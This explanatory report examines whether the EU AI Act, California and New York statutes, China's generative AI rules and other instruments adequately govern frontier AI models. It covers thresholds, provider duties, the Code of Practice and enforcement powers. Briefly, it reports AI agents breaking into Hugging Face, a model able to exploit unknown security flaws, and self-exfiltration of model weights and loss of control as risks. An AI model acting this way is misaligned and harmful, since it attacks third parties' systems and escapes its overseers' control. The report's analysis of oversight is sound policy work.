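# Whether existing AI laws are adequate for frontier models

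## What counts as a frontier model, a binding rule and an adequate one

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) are recent, but most are older than the models that worry governments most. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. China has regulated generative AI services since 2023. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Regulators, companies, think tanks and campaign groups disagree about whether these measures are adequate for the most capable models. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether any authority has yet used its powers. Much of it arises because people use "frontier model", "binding" and "adequate" in different senses.

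The question became pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic, a US developer, announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws unknown to the software's makers, reportedly in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general release, gave access to only a few operators of critical infrastructure, and set aside $100 million to help them fix the flaws the model could find. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an opinion piece from the same month, no regulator could have required this restraint, and no government could have stopped a company that decided to release such a model.

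The claim about governments soon became outdated, at least for the United States. In June the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week*, 2026), using export controls rather than a law about AI. In July agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) relays a warning from Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, that such incidents are likely to recur.

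### Models, systems and the frontier

An AI model, such as GPT-5.6, is a very large set of numbers produced by training. These numbers, called parameters or weights, turn an input such as a question into an output such as text. A system, such as ChatGPT, is what a company builds around a model so that people can use it. It can include a chat window, standing instructions, content filters and a connection to a browser or a payroll database.

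EU law distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3*, the Commission's online text of that part of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different systems. A GPAI system is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A "downstream provider" is anyone who builds a model into a system, whether the model is their own or another company's.

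The distinction between a model and a system matters because different rules, and often different authorities, apply to each. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises GPAI models, while national authorities supervise other AI systems within their borders. A recruitment tool that ranks job applicants falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in 2026 through the AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act. The model inside the tool falls under the GPAI rules, which the EU left on schedule. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore treats "postponement", the common description of the Omnibus, as incomplete, and for frontier models that description is close to wrong.

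A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, uses nearly the same definition and concludes that the term is "a moving relative benchmark". Today's frontier model will be ordinary in a year or two, even if nobody changes it.

A law needs a more precise definition than that. The AI Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is the GPAI model with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced GPAI models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.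 Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* lists two ways a model can enter this class. Either technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the Act, a model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

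The legal class and the frontier therefore only partly overlap. A model that led the field two years ago may have fallen well behind, but the presumption still applies to it because the amount of computation used to train it is fixed. A developer with better methods might also reach the frontier with less computation than the threshold, in which case classifying the model depends on an evaluation or a Commission decision.

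### Training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored as a fixed number of digits and an exponent. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach it, while ten thousand such chips running continuously would take less than twelve days. Laws use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model can do, and because more compute has generally meant more capability, though it is still a proxy. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), calls for an "initial threshold" to be adjusted as algorithms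 and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks of capability, a task that Article 51 gives to the European Commission. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, together with an ability to generate language or images, as the sign that a model is general-purpose.

### Law, codes and company policy

A binding instrument is a law, regulation or ratified treaty that creates legal duties. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a think-tank study of the Council of Europe treaty, cites a count of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast majority of which impose no enforceable obligations.

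Some voluntary documents are not tied to any binding rule. According to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), three US agencies published ten practices on 16 October 2026 for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Ignoring these practices does not itself break any law.

Other voluntary documents are tied to legal duties, so calling them "voluntary" can mislead. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice gives GPAI providers a way to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. A provider may decline to sign it but must still meet those obligations. Help Net Security describes the same arrangement for a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission's guidelines on GPAI models are not binding either, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the Commission will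 base its enforcement on them, so a provider that disregards them takes some risk.

Company policies are weaker still, since the company that wrote a policy can rewrite it. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public in April was a matter of company policy. Even if the decision was a good one, another developer with the same model could have released it to the public.

Signing a treaty expresses a state's support and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the full duties begin only with ratification and entry into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council member states, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories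 and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state.

A law can be in force before any authority has the power to enforce it. The AI Act's duties on GPAI providers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines for another year, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported just before the powers took effect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

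In early December 2026 the main instruments stood as follows.

| Instrument | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties on GPAI models | In force and enforceable | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: rules for high-risk systems | Enacted, not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
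| EU AI Omnibus | In force | Since 27 July 2026 |
| China: Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force | Since August 2023 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force | Since January 2026 |
| California: SB 53 | In force and enforceable | Since January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | January 2027 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signed, not in force | Open since 5 September 2024; EU ratified on 15 May 2026 |
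| US Congress: AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, Frontier Act, AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Introduced in 2026 |

### Four tests of adequacy

People who call a law adequate or inadequate may have different failings in mind. The law may not cover the dangerous model, it may require too little, there may be no authority checking compliance, or a minister may be able to stop enforcement with informal pressure. Each failing has its own test, and a law is adequate for a given model only if it passes all four.

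Reach is the test of whether the law applies to a given model, its developer and its stage of development. The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, yet a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Reach is also limited after release, because no authority can recall the copies once a developer publishes a model's weights, as Just Security observes of the Chinese company DeepSeek's release in January 2025.

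A law meets the duty test if it requires something that lowers the risk. Just Security criticises California and New York on this point because both states require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, but neither lets regulators halt a release or insist on particular safeguards. California's statute is aimed at catastrophes (50 deaths, or more than a billion dollars in damage), but it requires companies to report on their precautions. The same article criticises the EU Act for obliging providers to mitigate systemic risks without specifying by how much, by what means or how anyone would measure the result. Disclosure can lower risk if somebody competent reads the reports and has the power to respond, so judging duty often requires judging enforcement first.

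Enforcement requires an authority to have the power to act and to use it. The AI Office has the legal power to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order corrective steps and impose fines, but it needs enough staff to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the work ahead and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030. This judgment is a forecast and doesn't show that enforcement has failed, since the office has had its powers only since August.

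The last test, staying power, is whether rules or ad hoc orders decide what happens when a dangerous model appears. A law can change and still meet this test. The EU, for example, postponed its high-risk rules through a published regulation of the Parliament and the Council, which fixed the new dates in its text (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). An order aimed at a single company under no published criteria fails the test, because other developers cannot know in advance what would bring such an order on them, and they may start asking for permission that no statute requires.

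The GPPi study divides the subject differently, judging institutions by their robustness (resilience and adaptability), their effectiveness in delivering on their goals, and their democratic quality (inclusiveness, transparency and accountability). Robustness is close to staying power, and effectiveness covers most of duty and enforcement. Democratic quality has no full counterpart among the four tests, so a law written by a small group could pass all four. The omission is deliberate, because whether a law controls a dangerous model is a separate question from whether the right people had a say in writing it.

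### Four views of the existing laws

The European Commission is the most prominent defender of the view that existing laws are adequate. When enforcement began in August 2026, Virkkunen said that the AI Act gives "innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest", but warned that the most advanced models create risks "on an entirely new scale". Uuk cites reporting that Brussels is also seeking a global pact on AI, which suggests that the Commission does not think European law is enough on its own.

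The Future Society, a policy group, argues that the same law is untested and will prove too weak without more effort behind it. In an open letter to EU leaders, it joined Pour Demain and the safety organisation CeSIA in calling for enforcement that extends to fines and removal from the market. They also called for the means to verify what providers declare about their compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. They disagree with the Commission mainly over enforcement, and nobody in the dispute proposes scrapping the Act.

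Parts of the industry find the rules excessive. Critics of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, made two arguments that recur: that compute was the wrong proxy for risk, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would chill open-source development. The kill-switch objection has little force against SB 53, the milder law California later passed, but the compute objection applies to any law with a FLOP threshold, including the EU's.

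The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, argues that executive discretion is replacing law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic, and the think tank contends that this gave developers reason to treat the government's "voluntary" requests as conditions of release. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a power without published rules or explicit authority from Congress. It wants Congress to pass a statute creating a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

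## The case that the EU AI Act already covers frontier models

The European Commission's case starts from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which names no product or technique and so covers models released in 2026 as well as those released in 2024. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission's set of questions and answers, gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. These come from recital 110 of the Act, which also lists offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. The Act's preamble therefore already described risks of this kind when Anthropic announced that Mythos could break into ordinary software and when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

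Recitals are not legally binding, however, so the case depends on whether the operative articles cover every step from defining the models to penalising their providers. Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56) classifies the models and sets their providers' duties. Articles 88 to 94 let the Commission supervise the providers, and Article 101 lets it fine them. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus, but the text in the Official Journal of the European Union shows that they changed only one paragraph of these provisions, Article 56(6) on codes of practice.

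### How a model comes under the rules

The GPAI rules apply to any model that meets the Act's definition of general-purpose. A developer cannot avoid them by releasing a smaller, cheaper variant, which still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it met that definition (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, from the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

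Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually for a narrower purpose. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines. The guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the compute used to train the original model. A bank that fine-tunes a model for its call centre stays far below that, so the heavy duties remain with the developer that created the model's capabilities.

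Most of the duties also depend on the provider placing the model on the EU market, which covers more than selling access to it. Under the FAQ, the rules also apply to models inside a company's own AI systems, and to models it uses for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A firm that runs its search engine on its own model is therefore a provider, even if it never offers the model to anyone. The exemption for research and prototyping before release still applies, and it is one of the main points of dispute about the Act's reach.

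The European Commission's text of *Article 52* sets out how a model is classified as posing systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test of high-impact capabilities, normally by passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will do so. The second trigger matters most for a frontier developer. A company planning a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP knows before the run begins that the model will pass the threshold, so the two weeks start then, probably months before there is anything to release. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* likewise says that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. If the Commission learns by other means of a model that the provider did not report, it can designate the model anyway.

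A provider can contest the classification, but the Act makes this hard. The provider must submit its arguments with the notification and show that "exceptionally", because of the model's specific characteristics, a model above the threshold presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the arguments must concern the model's capabilities. For instance, a provider might submit test results showing that an inefficient training run used a lot of compute but produced a mediocre model. The provider bears the burden of proof throughout, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays classified as a systemic-risk model.

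Designation can bring in models that the compute presumption misses. The Commission must use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute (which the Commission may also infer from estimated cost, time or energy consumption) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. It also lists benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

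The later criteria address an objection to a compute threshold, that a model trained with less compute but given the right tools and enough users could be more dangerous than a model trained with more compute that has neither. In its 2024 answers, the Commission accepted that models below the state of the art can also pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it plan, remember and use tools. Critics still doubt that compute is a good first filter, but the Act also uses other criteria.

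A provider must wait six months after a designation before asking for a reassessment, and must give new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish and keep up to date a list of the models in the class, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

The Commission is responsible for updating the threshold and does not need a new law to do so. Under Article 51, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, it uses delegated acts, which amend technical parts of a law under authority from the legislators. Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. The authority runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. This power is the Commission's best answer to the complaint that a law from 2024 must be out of date by 2026, although it helps only if the Commission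 uses it.

### What providers must do

Article 53 sets out the duties of all providers of general-purpose AI models, whatever the model's size. They must keep technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. They must also give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' right to opt out of text and data mining, and must publish a summary of the content used for training. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing the model on the market, so that the AI Office has a contact within its jurisdiction.

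Developers who publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. A company that gives away a frontier model must therefore provide the AI Office with the same documentation as one that sells access to it. Without this limit on the exemption, open-weight developers in the United States and China could easily have avoided the duties.

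These duties produce information but would not by themselves make a dangerous model safer. *Article 55* adds duties that are meant to do so. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Finally, it must secure the model and its physical infrastructure. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) describes this as protection "against theft and misuse". Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the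 security duty supports all the others.

Two features of Article 55 support the Commission's case. The duty to mitigate covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release or use. The article also refers to the state of the art instead of listing tests, so providers have to keep up with the science. An evaluation that was acceptable in 2024, before models could work alone for many hours, would not satisfy the article today.

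The same flexibility has a drawback. Just Security complains that the duty to mitigate is too vague, which is fair as a description of Article 55. The Commission responds that the detail belongs in a code of practice, which experts can revise faster than legislators can amend a statute.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover the obligations in Article 53, which apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models. The safety and security chapter covers those in Article 55, which apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states,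 have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

The safety and security chapter requires signatories to examine four risks for every model in the class:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where a model makes such an attack easier to carry out or more destructive;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
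- cyber offence, where a model enables large and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, where a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take important decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their particular model might create, so the four are a minimum.

Each signatory writes a safety and security framework, a document that explains how the company will identify, analyse and accept or reject risks over the life of its models. The company has four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model to settle the framework, and then five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework's most important part defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability at which a risk becomes more serious. At least one tier must be beyond what the company's models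 have already reached. A tier for cyber offence might be the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended system without human help. The company states in advance what safeguards it would need at each tier, allows a margin for error in its tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company has to strengthen the safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

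The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, which is the weakest point of the arrangement. But the AI Office can see the risk tiers before a model reaches them, so a company that changes a tier's threshold just as its new model approaches it will have to explain why.

Before a signatory places a model on the market, it must write a model report for the AI Office describing the model and how it should behave, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the reasons for concluding that the remaining risks are acceptable. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days to complete the report if it delivers an interim version on time. The AI Office does not approve the report, and the signatory need not wait for a response, so in that sense the EU has no licensing system for frontier models. The report gives the Office a record of what the signatory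 knew and claimed at release, which the Office can compare with the model's later behaviour and use as the basis for an investigation.

The chapter requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model before release, in addition to the company's own tests, unless the model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe or the company searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The search exception is easy to criticise because the company conducts the search, but few organisations can test for risks such as biological weapons at the level the chapter requires.

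The chapter sets specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the Act requires "without undue delay." The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was, or may have been, involved.

| Incident | First report to the AI Office within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
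| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The table also includes self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. No ordinary product could cause such an incident, so including it shows how much the drafters had frontier models in mind.

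Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were among the first to sign the code. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 names, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign.

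xAI's partial signature does little to weaken this case, because the chapter it accepted is the one about frontier risks. Meta's refusal to sign matters more. Under the closing paragraphs of *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The AI Office then has to judge a system the company designed itself, without the dates and documents that signatories have agreed to.

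Signing the code of practice gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider who follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. Recital 41 of the Omnibus states that codes of practice do not create this presumption. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act, on the ground that documents with such limited legal effect do not need one. The Commission now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. A signatory can therefore rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still conclude that the company has broken the Act.

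### From a request for information to a fine

EU technology rules often suffer from divided enforcement, and most of the AI Act follows what *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid model. For general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, however, *Article 88* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the Commission exclusive enforcement powers. A frontier developer therefore has one supervisor for the whole EU and cannot seek out a more lenient national regulator.

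The AI Office does not have to wait for a provider to report a problem. Under Article 89, it can monitor whether providers comply, including whether signatories keep to the code. Companies that build on a model can also lodge complaints against its provider. Under Article 90, the scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the Office, can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can then use the following powers.

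| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand the provider's documentation and further information | The information is necessary to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model itself or through independent experts, with access through an interface or to the source code | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk; it must first consult the AI Board |
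| Corrective measures | 93(1)(a) and (b) | Require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, or require the provider to mitigate a risk | For mitigation, an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93(1)(c) | Limit the model's availability or take it off the EU market | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

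The Commission intends to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal meetings between the AI Office and a provider, and to use its formal powers only where dialogue is not enough. The Office held such dialogues throughout the year before it could fine anyone, and expected to intensify them afterwards.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act requires a formal request for information to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider remains responsible for the answers even if its lawyers supply them. Regulators learn most of what they know about frontier models from the developers, so the penalty for misleading answers matters nearly as much as the power to request information.

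Unlike laws that rely on disclosure, the Act lets the AI Office check a developer's claims by evaluating the model itself, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*. The Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first requesting information, so in an urgent case it could go straight to evaluation. Before asking for access, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer about internal testing and safeguards.

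In the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the power to require compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must use its separate power to require mitigation, which it can do only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. This could delay action by weeks when a dangerous model is already in use. The Commission can avoid the delay in two ways. It can restrict or withdraw a model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate", a condition that does not mention a prior evaluation, though a provider would certainly argue in court that the Commission should have tried a milder measure first. It can also fine a provider directly for breaching Article 55, because Article 101 covers infringement of any relevant provision of the Act.

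Most cases would probably end earlier. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take specific safety measures during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make that offer binding by decision and close the matter. A provider that later broke the commitment would be disregarding a legal decision, which is more serious than breaking an ordinary promise to a regulator.

*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical provider with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion, about eleven days' turnover. The calculation includes turnover from every country and line of business, so a company can't lower the maximum by showing that it earns little from AI or little in Europe. For providers with a turnover below €500 million,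 the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of its annual turnover.

These fines are maximums, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made, including those in the code, so a company that signed and tried to comply has an argument for a lower fine that Meta would lack. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 94 adds general procedural rights, such as the right to know the reasons for a measure. These protections are a large part of the Commission's claim to offer legal certainty.

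The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office, though talk of "postponement" tends to hide this. The Office now has exclusive supervision of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own GPAI model or on one from the same corporate group. Exceptions remain for systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, banking and the courts. For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day, which comes to about €5.5 million a day for the invented provider.

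Those inspection powers apply to systems, and the articles on models contain no similar powers. In practice the difference may be small, because the leading developers sell their models mainly through their own systems and keep the records of both in the same offices. But the Office must use what it collects this way for the purposes of the Act, and a developer that only licensed its model to others would be outside these powers. The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the annual budget.

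Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site run by the Future of Life Institute. Newer models have been subject to the duties from release. Because developers replace their leading models every few months, the delay now mostly applies to models that are no longer at the frontier.

### The objection that the Act asks too much

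In July 2025, a month before the GPAI duties began, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the Act. They complained that the rules were unclear, overlapped with other EU laws and would hold back European firms. Two weeks later Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the Code of Practice. He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He added that it would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hurt the European businesses that build on them. xAI supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright provisions an overreach.

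The companies had a good point about timing. The code went through three drafts and missed its May 2025 deadline, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it appeared only three weeks before the duties took effect. No company can rebuild its testing and reporting in three weeks, but the one-year grace period before enforcement eased the problem.

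Kaplan's claim that the code goes beyond the Act is harder to defend. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the code creates no binding obligations and that its stated purpose is to help providers meet existing duties without extending them. The strongest argument for the claim is that a voluntary code can become a practical minimum. If the AI Office knows the code well, it may measure every alternative against it, and a company that offers less would have to explain why.

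Meta is partly right about legal uncertainty. "Acceptable" risk has no legal definition, and nobody has yet tested in court what "alternative adequate means" are. The European Commission's reply, in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, is that signing reduces both paperwork and uncertainty. This is true compared with not signing, but signatories gain only limited certainty because signing doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. Uncertainty also gives providers a reason to stay well within the rules, because they don't know exactly where the limits are.

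The cost argument is weaker for frontier models than for most things the Act regulates. The safety duties apply to a small number of providers, and a training run above 10^25 FLOP costs far more than the evaluations and reports that go with it. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. This is some evidence that they can bear the duties, though companies also sign such documents to stay on good terms with a regulator. Even Mistral AI, which had asked for the pause, has signed.

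The legislators eventually granted part of what the companies wanted. They postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards companies needed were late and many member states had not set up their authorities. The European Commission had proposed linking the start of those rules to the availability of such support. GPAI providers had little claim to a delay on these grounds, because their code of practice had been available since July 2025 and they had a single supervisor in Brussels.

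## What Chinese algorithm and generative AI rules require of frontier models

Before a developer can release a public chatbot in China, officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, test the chatbot with questions and can withhold their acceptance until its answers satisfy them. By contrast, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can release a frontier model without waiting for the AI Office's approval.

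China still had no general AI law in early December 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026). It regulates frontier models through narrower rules, most of which each cover one kind of online service. None of them sets a compute threshold or creates a special class for the most capable models. A frontier model usually comes under these rules because of the service a company builds on it.

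### The rules since 2022

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), China was the first country to bring into effect detailed, binding regulations on common uses of AI. The Algorithm Recommendation Provisions, in force since March 2022, apply to companies that use algorithms to select or rank what people in mainland China see in news feeds, short-video apps, search engines and online shops. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not use a shopper's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, according to the law-firm overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* attributes the provisions to a fear that algorithms could manipulate public opinion without anyone being accountable. For the same reason, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC if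 its service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", meaning that it could influence what many people think or bring them to act together.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions followed in January 2023. They bind companies that offer machine-generated text, speech, music, images or virtual people, and companies that supply the underlying technology. Both must file if the service could influence public opinion. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for the products it sells to businesses.

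The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC issued with six other government bodies, have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including those that customers' software reaches through an application programming interface (API). In AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the output as if it had produced the content itself. The provider must uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, train on data from lawful sources and obtain consent to use personal information unless another law allows its use. Article 17 repeats the duty of providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and make a filing.

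Since September 2025, separate rules have required companies that generate content with AI to label it with both a visible or audible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for these labels. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, records that by February 2026 regulators were cracking down on false information posted without them.

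The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives developers no detailed new AI duties. The law matters to them mainly for its penalties, because the Interim Measures leave most punishment to the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes.

The most recent rules, in force since 15 July 2026, bind companies whose AI imitates a human personality, such as a virtual companion. They ban AI partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI. A draft would also have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on their conversations. Almost all providers use such data, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the CAC to soften or drop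 this requirement.

### How a chatbot gets its filing number

Suppose a Shanghai company trains its own language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot called Heron. The company needs a full filing, as does any company that fine-tunes a model or runs one on its own servers, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells help with the procedure. If Heron instead ran on another company's filed model through an API, the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could register it without a full filing.

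The company first tests the model itself, using the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but its introduction links it to filing and registration, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

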